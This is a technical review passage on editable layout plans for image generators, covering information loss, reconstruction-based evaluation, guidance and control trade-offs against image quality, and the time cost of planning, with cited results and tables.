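
The left side is the information that the bottleneck loses, or how much someone who has read the layout could still learn about the wanted picture from the request. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) uses the same relationship to define an ideal representation, for which this quantity is zero.

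If half of all requests ask for a lonely poster and half for a cheerful one, the mood carries one bit of information. A planner that draws the same layout for both loses the whole bit. A better planner might convey loneliness by putting the woman far from everyone else and choosing greyer colours. If a reader could then guess the mood from the layout nine times out of ten, the loss would fall to $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.47 bits. A missing field therefore does less harm when the planner can express the idea through other fields.

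Mutual information can't be negative, so the planner's layout never contains more information about the wanted picture than the request did. The user's edits can add more, because the user knows things that the request left out. For example, if the request didn't mention the markings on the user's dog, planning didn't lose them, but the user can add them only if the layout has a place for them.

### Describing a picture and drawing it again

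Nobody can calculate this loss for real requests, because that would require the probability of every picture a person might want. Researchers instead use text-as-a-bottleneck reconstruction, which checks how closely a renderer can redraw an existing picture from its description alone. Gutflaish and colleagues chose this test because people struggle to check an image against a 1,000-word caption but can easily compare two images. Raters can also judge the result against the original rather than by their own taste.

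Kachlon and colleagues ran the test on 60 images that were not in BBQ's training data. A separate vision–language model wrote the descriptions. BBQ and FIBO received captions in their own formats. The other two models were each tried with three formats, including BBQ's captions and ordinary prose with exact colour codes, and the best result was used.

| BBQ against | Images where raters found BBQ's reconstruction closer, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
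|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | 93.3% | 82.1–97.7% |
| FIBO | 76.1% | 62.1–86.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.2% | 50.8–77.3% |

The result against Nano Banana Pro is consistent with 30 wins in 46 untied images, plus 14 ties. Its interval starts barely above 50%, so BBQ's real advantage over that model could be very small. The comparison with FIBO is more useful for designing a representation, because FIBO's captions describe position and colour in words, while BBQ's use numbers. Colour names were almost as accurate as RGB values in the earlier colour test, so the boxes probably account for more of the gain than the RGB values do. BBQ also had extra training, which may have helped.

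Win rates don't measure how close either reconstruction came to the original. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reconstruction could stand in for the original. Thirteen models wrote prose captions, Qwen-Image drew pictures from them, and vision–language models tried to answer questions about the pictures or find objects in them. The table gives the average score for the originals and for the best captioning model in each group of tasks. Scores are accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the overlap between boxes (IoU) as a percentage.

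| Task | Original images | Best reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| Maths and diagrams | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Reading text | 61.4 | 41.5 |
| Locating objects | 36.5 | 23.7 |

The small drop in maths is weak evidence that captions preserve diagrams, because the model answered only a third of those questions correctly from the original images. The drops are larger for lettering and position, which is a good argument for using a layout, since it has fields for both.

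Tang and colleagues point out, though, that the renderer may misspell a word or mirror a scene that the caption described correctly. The score can also be too high, because a simplified picture may be easier to answer questions about than the original.

### Similarity by number of regions

Reve measured how reconstruction improves as a layout gets longer. It used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists for two images:

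$$S(y, \hat y) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(\hat y)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(\hat y)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ is the CLIP network, $y$ is the original and $\hat y$ is the reconstruction. Identical images score 1.

| Regions in the layout | CLIP similarity | Gain per added region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.0040 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.0008 |
| 30 | 0.923 | 0.0010 |
| 40 | 0.927 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.929 | 0.0002 |

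The first ten regions provide more than 60% of the total gain, and each of the last ten adds a twentieth as much as each of the first ten. The early regions presumably cover the main objects, and the later ones cover smaller things such as buttons on a coat. The curve may also flatten because the gain is measured with CLIP, which was trained on captions. Captions rarely mention buttons, so CLIP may barely detect a detail that a designer would notice at once.

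Reve says that prose, however detailed, can never reproduce an image faithfully. The curve doesn't establish that layouts are better, because long prose captions can also score highly on the same measure, CLIP similarity. In Tang and colleagues' tests, scores ranged from 0.778 for brief captions to 0.935 for the best detailed ones, without any boxes. These scores and the curve's come from different experiments, so comparing them can't show whether prose or layouts work better.

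Reve doesn't give the number of images, the version of CLIP or the score for unrelated pictures, which would normally be well above zero. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of vision in monkeys, used a similar describe-and-redraw test and included a baseline of randomly chosen images. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether Reve's score of 0.929 means that the redrawn image is close to the original or only that it shows the same kind of scene.

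### Mood, gesture, rhythm and relations

Some content is easy to describe in words. In *Neural Computers* (2026), a model generated video of computer terminals, where nearly everything that matters is text in a certain place. Replacing captions that summarised the screen (55 words on average) with captions that transcribed it (76 words) raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 21.9 to 26.9 decibels, reducing the squared error by about two-thirds. Adding twenty words to a description of a park would improve pixel accuracy much less.

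A gesture can be encoded in few bits, but the encoding is hard to read. A stick figure with 17 joints needs about 340 bits at the layout's precision, only about five times as many as one box with its colour. Most people, however, couldn't picture the pose from a list of coordinates. FIBO's captions have fields for pose and expression, but the word "trotting", though readable, doesn't specify the position of the legs. A draggable drawing of the stick figure would be both readable and precise, but it still wouldn't record whether the dog looks tired.

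Mood is harder to express because it belongs to the whole picture. Setting a mood field to "lonely" doesn't specify whether the system should change the light, the colours or the distance between people. Training labels for such a field are also unreliable. Gutflaish and colleagues found that vision–language models describe objective content well, but their subjective judgements tend to be flattering. The team added scores from two programs that predict how attractive an image looks, but these wouldn't help separate lonely from peaceful.

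Rhythm depends on a pattern across entries. If ten lamp posts line the park's path, with the gaps shrinking into the distance, ten boxes can record every position, but a user who wants wider gaps has to move all ten. A program could store the spacing as a rule and let the user change one number. Music has a similar problem when a player slows down through a phrase, because the slowing is spread across many notes.

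The number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of regions in an image. Fifty regions form 1,225 pairs, and a complete list would need an entry for each pair as well as for relations among three or more regions, so designers have to choose what to leave out. In *Panoptic Captioning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest text that captures an image's essential content. Their format records labels, bounding boxes, attributes, relations and the overall state of the image, such as its lighting. It deliberately omits details such as tiny particles on the ground, although an advertisement for a vacuum cleaner would need them.

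The planner or captioning model may also leave out details that the representation can express. *RICO* (Wang, Cai et al., 2025) reports that both people and models overlook attributes and spatial relations when they describe images. Its system generates an image from the caption, compares it with the original, and revises the caption based on the differences. After two rounds, the accuracy of one model's captions rose from 42.0% to 59.0% on a test of image details, and from 32.4% to 59.5% on questions about relative position. Some apparent limits of language are therefore careless omissions. An image tool could use the same loop to fill in a layout for an existing picture, but not for one the user has only imagined.

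### Ways to record more

The most direct remedy is to add fields. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says prose is often not enough for diagrams and flowcharts, so the model's developers used structured captions that list entities, attributes and relations. Each new field gives users more to read, and FIBO's captions are already longer than most people would want to check before making a small edit. An interface can hide rarely used fields, but then users won't notice a bad value in a hidden field. New fields also create more ways for the file to contradict itself, as happened when the boxes were moved apart but the entry still read "hugging".

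Free text can describe anything the user can put into words, such as "the last warm evening of the year". It is easy to read and doesn't need a new field for each idea. But it is imprecise. Many different pictures fit that phrase, and the user can't make the evening 10% warmer as they could with a number.

Text also becomes hard to read when the network writing it is trained mainly for reconstruction. In *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to write 75 tokens from which a fixed image generator could redraw the original image. The network produced what they call a "scrambled caption", made up of relevant words with little grammar. Pictures that a different generator drew from these captions had an FID of 6.43, against 8.08 for pictures drawn from captions written by people. The lower FID is only indirect evidence that each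 picture came closer to its original.

Wei and colleagues kept the generator fixed because training the writer and the renderer together can turn the text into a code that only that renderer can interpret. The renderer might reconstruct images very well from this code, but a user couldn't read or edit it.

A reference image can supply details that words and boxes leave out. Reve's layouts let users attach one to a region, so a photograph of the user's terrier could supply the dog's markings. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes 1.6 million bits uncompressed, compared with 64 for the dog's box and colour. But the user can't tell from the photograph which features the renderer will copy. The renderer may copy the collar, the pose or the indoor lighting along with the markings, and the user may have to find another photograph or add overriding text to remove any of these.

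Simpler visual references give users more control over which features the output keeps. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) describes systems that send edge or colour maps to keep a reconstruction close to the original. An edge map of the terrier would fix its outline without copying its lighting, but would lose most of its markings.

The last remedy is a side channel, such as giving the renderer the original request along with the layout. This gives the user nothing more to read, but edits can lose their effect. The decoder in *Source-Anchored Visual Autoregression for Extreme Image Compression* (2026), for example, receives a caption and a small amount of compressed image data. Replacing the captions with ones from other pictures raised LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, only from about 0.427 to 0.450, and removing the caption had almost the same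 effect. This robustness is useful in compression, but in an editor the user would be able to rewrite the caption and see little change.

Developers can measure how much a model relies on a side channel that bypasses its named concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replaced the side channel's content in image classifiers with a value that didn't depend on the image, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the named concepts already identified both.

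Debot and Marra then penalised predictions that changed when they disabled the side channel. This made the models respond more to edits of their concepts. One model that judged whether a face looked young came to rely on concepts such as grey hair instead of unnamed numbers, and its accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Accuracy fell much more when a model could only add up its concepts with fixed weights. Such a model can't represent a rule like "one or the other, but not both", so it needs the side channel even when its concepts include every relevant fact.

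The side channel also becomes harder to restrain as the list gets less complete. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits it by randomly switching off parts of it during training. At a rate of 10%, predictions stopped depending mainly on the concepts once the researchers had removed about 40% of the concepts. A layout that lacks many of the fields its users need would probably also require stronger limits, which would block more of the information the side channel was meant to supply.

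## Does control lower the quality of the output?

In principle, splitting a generator into a planner and a renderer doesn't lower quality. Suppose the planner chooses each layout $z$ with the correct probability given the request $x$, and the renderer chooses each picture $y$ with the correct probability given $x$ and $z$. The product of the two probabilities, summed over all layouts, is then $p(y \mid x)$, so a user who edits nothing gets each picture with the same probability as from a perfect direct generator. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's DALL·E 2 paper, uses this argument to justify generating in two stages, although its intermediate representation is a list of numbers that people can't read.

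Real planners and renderers are imperfect. If $q$ stands for the probabilities of the actual system, its total error is at most the planner's error plus the renderer's average error:

$$D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x)\big) \le D\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\, D\big(p(y|z,x)\,\|\,q(y|z,x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, and the average is over layouts from the perfect planner.

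If a lonely poster and a cheerful one have the same layout, the renderer in a strict bottleneck has to use the same probabilities for both, so its error can't reach zero however well developers train it.

Edits can lower quality further when they create layouts that few good pictures fit, such as one with the tall, narrow box for the dog.

Direct generators also make errors, so we can't infer from any of this whether a real system with an editable plan will produce better or worse pictures than one without.

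### Running reComposer without a user

Li and colleagues tested this by running reComposer without user edits. The planner wrote the plan, and Gemini 3 Pro Image generated the image from it. For comparison, they sent the original prompts directly to the same image model.

| Benchmark | Direct prompt | reComposer's plan | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.883 | 0.884 | +0.001 (−0.015 to +0.016) |
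| Qwen-Image-Bench (0 to 100) | 60.2 | 56.9 | −3.4 (−4.1 to −2.6) |

The benchmarks measure different things. GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts that test skills such as counting and comparison, and its score reflects only whether the picture matches the prompt. Qwen-Image-Bench has 1,000 prompts and also covers qualities such as aesthetics and realism. Its judge model scores each picture on whichever of 56 facets apply, giving 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for an excellent rating.

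Direct prompting scored higher on all 21 facets with a statistically significant difference. These are some of them, with failure rates calculated from the published counts:

| Facet | Failures, direct prompt | Failures, with plan | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual generation | 12% | 63% | −41.7 |
| Text accuracy | 23% | 46% | −23.9 |
| Information visualisation | 21% | 46% | −23.5 |
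| Font | 7% | 20% | −15.6 |
| Animals | 53% | 69% | −15.5 |
| Objects | 45% | 58% | −11.9 |
| Naturalness | 35% | 41% | −6.5 |

The largest losses mostly involve lettering. One prompt described a magazine cover with the big title "FORM", but the planned version used the word only as part of a subtitle and added other text. Another asked for a poster in English and Chinese, and the planned version left out the Chinese. The image model doesn't receive any wording that the planner omits, so even a small omission can ruin a title.

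Li and colleagues also traced many failures to the preview pictures that reComposer makes for some of its cards. These previews can contain placeholder text, which the image model copied into the final picture beside the requested words or instead of them. In the paper's example prompt, the instructions for the composition preview tell the model to ignore its colours, style and lighting, but don't mention text. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the previews might help.

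Lettering probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the scores for animals and naturalness fell too. The counts also come from slightly different sets of pictures. For example, the judge rated text accuracy in 355 of the direct pictures but only 297 of the planned ones. When Li and colleagues compared only pairs where the judge had rated both pictures on the same facet, they found just one facet where the plan lost more than half the comparisons. But many pairs tied, so the plan could still have lost far more often than it won on the other facets.

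A test without users measures how good the planner's defaults are and how much the extra steps reduce quality. This matters in practice because many people will accept a plan unchanged. It can't measure how good the pictures are after someone edits the plan. Li and colleagues point out that users would normally enter or correct important text themselves, and describe the results as a floor on the system's performance. That seems too strong, because people in He and colleagues' study of errands often made perfect plans worse, and a user of reComposer could do the same.

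### Why stronger guidance reduces variety

Image generators have a setting that makes them follow the request more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. During training, they randomly withheld the condition $c$ (in their experiments, a category such as "malamute"), so that one network learned to predict the noise in a picture both with and without it. When the network generates a picture, it makes both predictions at every step, and the software combines them:

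$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t)$$

At $w = 0$, this is the ordinary prediction for the condition. A larger $w$ exaggerates the condition's effect, much as the "funny" slider in Malleable Prompting does for words. The condition could also be a layout.

The resulting pictures approximately follow a new distribution:

$$\tilde p(y \mid c) \propto p(y \mid c)\; p(c \mid y)^w$$

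The second factor favours pictures whose condition is easy to guess. Suppose half of a model's pictures of a terrier show the dog clearly from the side, and half show it partly hidden in long grass. A viewer would correctly guess "terrier" 80% of the time from the clear pictures and 20% of the time from the hidden ones. At $w = 1$, the share of clear pictures rises from 50% to 80%, and at $w = 3$ it reaches 98.5%. Nearly every picture now obviously contains a terrier, but the pictures of the dog in the grass, which were just as realistic, have almost disappeared.

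Ho and Salimans measured the effect on 128-by-128-pixel pictures from ImageNet's categories. The Inception score in this table is high when an image-recognition network classifies the pictures confidently.

| Guidance $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. With more guidance, the pictures became easier to recognise, but FID got much worse. FID gets worse when pictures lack variety, even if each one looks good. Ho and Salimans found that individual pictures generally improved as variety fell, although strong guidance also produced saturated colours. At a high $w$, the combined prediction lies well beyond both of the network's own predictions, which probably contributes to the saturation.

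Developers still face this trade-off. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, a documentation page for one of Black Forest Labs' models, lists guidance values from 1.5 to 10 and warns that higher values make the model follow the prompt more strictly "at the cost of realism". Bamberger and colleagues similarly observed that text can sound stilted when it follows a plan too strictly.

Strong guidance can also make edits change more than the user asked for. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which changes single attributes of faces, raising the guidance made the requested changes more effective, but it reduced realism, as measured by FID, and preserved less of the original image.

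Some of the lost variety can be recovered. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 reduced variety, but that choosing the starting noise differently increased it at every setting. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces variety in the overall picture when applied in the early steps and in fine details when applied in the late steps. With strong late guidance, the flying cars in several pictures of a futuristic city were nearly identical. The paper therefore recommends concentrating guidance in the middle steps.

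An editable layout may make some of this loss matter less. If the planner proposes several different arrangements, the user still has a choice even when the renderer draws each one in much the same way.

### From rough strokes to realistic pictures

Researchers described a trade-off between realism and control before most people had used a text-to-image model. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, let users paint a rough picture and turned it into a realistic one. Their method adds random noise to the painting and then has a diffusion model remove it:

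$$y_{t_0} = y_{\text{guide}} + \sigma(t_0)\,\varepsilon$$

The setting $t_0$ runs from 0 to 1 and determines the amount of noise, $\sigma(t_0)$. In the crude SVG version of the park poster, the woman is a red rectangle. If the model starts from this image with very little noise, she stays a red rectangle. With the maximum noise, nothing of the image survives, and the model generates a random realistic picture. An intermediate amount hides the rectangle's hard edges but leaves a tall red patch, which the model can turn into a woman in a red coat.

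Meng and colleagues proved that the result can't move arbitrarily far from the painting. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert y_{\text{guide}} - y \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the picture and $C$ limits the size of the network's corrections. When $\sigma(t_0)$ is small, so is the right side, and the result has to stay close to the painting. If no realistic picture is that close, the result can't be realistic. For a completely white canvas, even the nearest realistic picture may be far away, so the user has to accept a large departure from it.

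For reasonable paintings, Meng and colleagues found that values of $t_0$ from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well. They suggest asking the user whether a first attempt should be more realistic or more faithful, and using the answers to narrow down the setting. They also report that SDEdit turned rough strokes into more realistic and more faithful pictures than earlier methods did. A better method can therefore improve both qualities, even though each method still involves a trade-off between them.

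Later systems can also produce worse pictures when they exactly enforce an input or edit that only roughly fits the request, as when someone supplies the outline of a terrier but asks for a fox. *SemanticControl* (2025) tested ControlNet on such inputs. Reducing the control strength from 1.0 to 0.4 improved all four scores in its comparison, for both depth maps and edges.

### Why the closest copy can be the hardest to edit

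A related trade-off appeared when researchers tried to edit real photographs with StyleGAN, the face generator used in the concept bottleneck experiments. They first had to find a code that made StyleGAN reproduce the photograph, a step called *inversion*. They could then adjust the code to turn the head or change the person's apparent age.

StyleGAN normally feeds one list of 512 numbers, its *style code*, into all of its layers. For many photographs, no single code reproduces the picture exactly. Giving each layer its own list allows a much closer copy. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels then needs 18 lists, or 9,216 numbers. But StyleGAN was not trained on such combinations, and editing them often produced distorted pictures.

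*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks that find these codes. The researchers trained one only to copy the photograph. They trained the other to keep its codes close to those StyleGAN normally uses, which often made the copy less accurate. Then they edited both versions and asked 87 people which results looked more realistic.

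| | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error (LPIPS), accurate codes | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Copying error (LPIPS), familiar codes | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Preferred edits made with familiar codes | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| FID after editing, accurate codes | 62.5 | 12.9 | 40.5 |
| FID after editing, familiar codes | 81.1 | 15.4 | 35.3 |

People strongly preferred the edits made with familiar codes. These codes gave less accurate copies of faces and horses, but for cars the copying error was the same to two decimal places, so the trade-off varies with the subject.

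The other network's edits of faces and cars scored better on FID, but people liked them less. Tov and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of a system that adds a realistic beard to every man. Each picture would look fine, but FID would get worse because the collection would have too many beards. Several of the best-known claims that control does or does not lower quality are based on FID alone.

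### Removing the "quality tax" on faces

An influential paper on controllable faces described lower quality as an inevitable result of adding control. Its system, DiscoFaceGAN, let users set a face's identity, expression, lighting and angle through a *3D morphable model*, which describes a face with a short list of numbers. DiscoFaceGAN had an FID of 12.9 (lower is better), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 without these controls.

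*'Tax-free' 3DMM Conditional Face Generation* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023; presented at a 2024 conference as *Removing the Quality Tax in Controllable Face Generation*) argued that unnecessary training constraints caused the loss in quality. Earlier systems used extra penalties and hand-written rules to stop one control from affecting another, and these also restricted what the generator could produce.

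Their own generator works in three steps:

1. Graphics software turns the chosen numbers into a simple picture of the face, with two maps of its surface colour and shape.
2. A network converts these into features and feeds them to each layer of the generator.
3. A separate model estimates the numbers from the finished face, and training penalises any difference from the numbers the user chose.

Changing the expression mostly alters the maps around the mouth and eyes, so it leaves the other controls largely unaffected even without a special penalty. Early in training, the generated faces are too poor to give meaningful estimates, so Huang and colleagues blended them with the simple rendered face.

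| System | FID | Separation of identity | Separation of expression | Separation of angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, no face controls | 3.78 | | | |
| Huang and colleagues | 4.51 | 1.02 | 3.22 | 1245 |
| 3D-FM GAN | 12.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DiscoFaceGAN | 12.9 | 0.37 | 1.64 | 829 |

Separation scores are higher when changing one control doesn't affect the others. The new system beat DiscoFaceGAN on both quality and control, and removed over 90% of the FID gap between the older systems and StyleGAN2. No human raters confirmed the improvement, but an eight-point difference is much harder to dismiss than a one-point difference.

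Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when their system edits real photographs, a more accurate copy is still harder to edit. But the system can control a newly generated face without lowering image quality, and that case is closer to a user editing a layout before rendering.

Newer work on edge maps and depth maps also suggests that control can improve with little loss of quality. *PixelControl* (2026) reports that its pictures follow these inputs more closely than those of earlier methods and still look natural. *CPO* (2025) achieved better control than ControlNet++, an improved version of ControlNet, with little effect on quality, though its FID on the HumanArt dataset was worse than the original ControlNet's.

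### Reve's comparison with prompt-based models

Reve goes further, claiming that planning a layout improves the pictures. It ran what it calls a large-scale ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its effect. It reports that layout models consistently beat prompt-based models of the same size and produced "significantly better images across the board". It also found that quality improved when the layout model planned more regions.

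This is the most direct test of an editable layout against direct generation, but Reve published almost no details about it. Reve doesn't give the model sizes, training data, number of pictures or scores for the comparison, or say whether people or software judged the results. Its high position on a public leaderboard in June 2026 doesn't show how layouts affect quality, because the leaderboard compares whole products that differ in more than their use of layouts.

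Models of equal size may also use different amounts of computation. A layout model writes out its regions before drawing, and Reve compares extra regions to extra room for thinking. Some of the improvement in the pictures might therefore come from the extra computation rather than the layout, and a prompt-based model that wrote a long description first might gain as much.

Reve's result is compatible with reComposer's because Reve trained its model to work with layouts, while reComposer passes its plan to an existing image model as a long prompt with attached pictures. Concept bottlenecks showed a similar difference. FID barely worsened when researchers trained the generator around the bottleneck, but it worsened by about two points when they added an autoencoder to a finished generator. Quality seems easier to maintain when the renderer learns to use the editable representation during training.

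### Better reconstruction and better control

The choice of renderer also limits how much control is possible. In most current image generators, an *autoencoder* compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, a diffusion model works on that grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result back into pixels. *A Tilted Seesaw* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) studies how this compression affects control.

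Suppose $\phi$ is a program that extracts the edges from a picture. If $\hat y$ is the picture after compression and decoding, the *condition drift* is the difference between the edges before and after:

$$\Delta(y) = \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(\hat y) \rVert$$

Cao and colleagues proved that even a diffusion model that perfectly learned the compressed pictures would, on average, miss the requested edges by exactly this amount. If the autoencoder always blurs the dog's collar, training the diffusion model further will not sharpen the collar.

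They then tested 33 versions of six autoencoders. Reconstruction accuracy, measured pixel by pixel, correlated very strongly with low drift (rank correlations above 0.96). The FID of generated pictures barely correlated with drift (around 0.1 for most measures). Developers who choose an autoencoder by FID alone may therefore get one that is hard to control.

Cao and colleagues trained ControlNet with two of the autoencoders to see what happens in practice:

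| Measure | VA-VAE | RAE |
|---|---|---|
| FID without spatial control | 2.17 | 1.51 |
| Pixel accuracy of reconstruction (decibels) | 24.5 | 18.4 |
| FID with edge control | 11.6 | 76.3 |
| Error in edges | 0.196 | 0.202 |
| FID with depth control | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| Error in depth | 0.128 | 0.197 |

RAE made better pictures without spatial control but far worse ones with it. Its depth errors were about 50% higher, while its edge errors were only slightly higher. Training with RAE was also slower and less stable, so some of its poor FID may come from the difficulty of training rather than from drift, and a comparison of two autoencoders can't separate these causes.

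Good reconstruction doesn't have to lower ordinary quality either. UAE, another of the six autoencoders, had the most accurate reconstructions and an FID of 1.68, close to RAE's 1.51.

More detail helps if the renderer has learned to use it, which is why these results are compatible with those of Tov and colleagues, who found that more accurate copies were harder to edit. Their accurate codes were unlike any that StyleGAN had been trained on, whereas a diffusion model is trained on the same kind of autoencoder codes that it later has to produce.

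### Quality isn't a single measure

A system can improve on one aspect of quality while getting worse on another. *Trade-offs in Image Generation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRIG, a benchmark for studying these interactions. It covers ten dimensions, including realism, originality, style and *relation* (whether people and objects have the right positions and relationships). Each of its 40,200 tasks targets a pair of dimensions, and a vision–language model scores the results on both.

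One prompt described a couple walking hand in hand at sunset, with the man on the left. The model Janus-Pro produced one picture with the correct positions but poor realism (0.70 for relation and 0.25 for realism), and another that looked realistic but had the man and woman the wrong way round (0.44 and 0.76). The two scores did not conflict in every picture, since one of a river between black rocks and dead trees scored 0.80 for relation and 0.87 for realism.

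Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs of dimensions by how the scores moved together across many pictures:

- *Synergy*: at least 80% of pictures scored well on both.
- *Bottleneck*: at least half scored poorly on both.
- *Tilt*: a high score on one often came with a low score on the other.
- *Dispersion*: the two scores had little relationship, or moved in opposite directions.

Researchers tested 14 models on text-to-image generation and on tasks that start from an existing picture, such as editing. In text-to-image generation, realism often rose with originality and accurate content, but tended to conflict with following a requested style. In editing, realism and style still conflicted, but realism and originality no longer rose together. The researchers suspect that some qualities rise together because developers have long used the same few measures to improve their models. If so, some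 patterns that look like laws of image generation may result from what developers chose to optimise.

Training also eased the trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model Sana on examples that scored well on several dimensions at once. Its realism score rose from 0.57 to 0.60, its relation score from 0.63 to 0.67 and its style score from 0.69 to 0.70. The gains are small, and the researchers used the same kind of automatic score to choose the training examples and to judge the results, so the model may partly have learned whatever raises that kind of score.

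A layout could help with the couple at sunset by fixing who stands on the left before the renderer starts on the light and shadows. TRIG has no tasks with boxes or layouts, so it doesn't test whether this would also make the picture more realistic.

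## What does the extra stage cost in time and effort?

An editable plan delays the first picture because the renderer can't start until the planner has finished. The user can easily take longer to read and correct the plan than the planner took to write it. The extra stage can still save time overall if it means fewer attempts later.

### Where the time goes

Most planners are language models, which write one token after another. The planning time $p$ is therefore roughly

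$$p = t_0 + \frac{n}{s}$$

where $t_0$ is the wait before the first token, $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is the number written per second. At 100 tokens per second, a FIBO caption of average length (1,160 tokens) takes about 12 seconds. A bare list of boxes is much quicker. ATLAS, an image generator from Tencent, writes each object as a label and four coordinates, with one token per coordinate, so 15 objects need fewer than 100 tokens.

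Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think, Plan, Paint*, timed ATLAS with and without its extra stages. ATLAS first reasons in words about the request, then writes a layout that the user can edit, and then draws. The table gives seconds per image for two sizes of model. (For the smaller size, the first two rows come from BAGEL, the model that ATLAS extends.)

| Before drawing | 7 billion parameters | 80 billion parameters |
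|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.3 | 143.9 |
| Written reasoning | 98.7 | 155.2 |
| Written reasoning and a layout | 99.4 | 156.5 |

The layout adds about one second, and the reasoning adds about 11. Together they make the smaller model 14% slower and the larger one 9% slower. The reasoning helps the smaller model much more. On prompts with complicated spatial instructions, a judge model's score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 for the smaller model's layouts and from 78.8 to 84.3 for the larger model's. A developer with a strong planner might reasonably skip the reasoning.

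How long planning takes can depend more on the hardware and the connection than on the length of the plan. In *HiMe* (2026), a system for controlling robots, planners using either of two models wrote about 520 to 530 tokens per call. The median call took 6.8 seconds with a model on a local machine and 38.6 seconds with GPT-4o over a remote connection.

Waiting for a longer plan doesn't always produce a better image, either. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a test in which an image model redrew one picture from four prose descriptions of different lengths. The longer descriptions elaborated on the same content but didn't improve the result. A test on one picture can't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to prefer a short list of useful fields to a long description.

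Some systems also check and revise their plans. *Agentic Designer* (2026), which arranges furniture in rooms, took 8.6 seconds for a bedroom and 24.0 for a living room. A version that wrote each arrangement once, without checking it, took 3.9 and 9.9 seconds.

Previews add calls to an image model because reComposer draws one for each card that describes something visual, such as a subject or a background. One participant's plan had four subject cards, so with a background and a composition it would need six previews before the final picture. The preview model in reComposer's automatic tests uses up to 2,520 tokens per image, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, so six previews could use about 15,000. The software could draw them all at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

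Drawing every intermediate step as a picture takes far longer. *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (2026) compared two ways for a model to solve a maze by drawing on it. Drawing the whole solution at once took about 7.5 seconds. Drawing one step at a time took 29 to 41 calls and 288 to 710 seconds, and solved fewer mazes.

Developers can avoid much of this delay by keeping the reasoning inside the network. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) introduces LatentMorph, which reasons in internal activations and only when the picture seems to need it. LatentMorph was faster than systems that stopped to write out their reasoning or decode partial pictures, but it doesn't give users a plan they can edit.

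### How many attempts must a plan save?

Suppose a user spends $u$ seconds on each attempt, the renderer takes $r$ seconds, and the planner takes $p$. If the user needs $k$ attempts with direct generation and $m$ with a plan, the total times are

$$T_{\text{direct}} = k(u+r), \qquad T_{\text{planned}} = p + m(u+r)$$

For example, if $u = 10$, $r = 20$ and $p = 8$, six direct attempts take 180 seconds and two planned attempts take 68. If the first attempt is good enough either way, direct generation takes 30 seconds and planned generation takes 38.

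Planning is faster when

$$k - m > \frac{p}{u+r}$$

With these numbers the right side is about 0.27, so a plan breaks even if it saves roughly one attempt for every four pictures. ATLAS's smaller model takes about 12 seconds for reasoning and layout and 87 for drawing. If the user again spends 10 seconds per attempt, the plan has to save one attempt for every eight pictures. With a renderer that took five seconds, the same planner would have to save about four attempts for every five pictures. As renderers get faster, planning therefore has to save more attempts to break even, unless planners speed up too.

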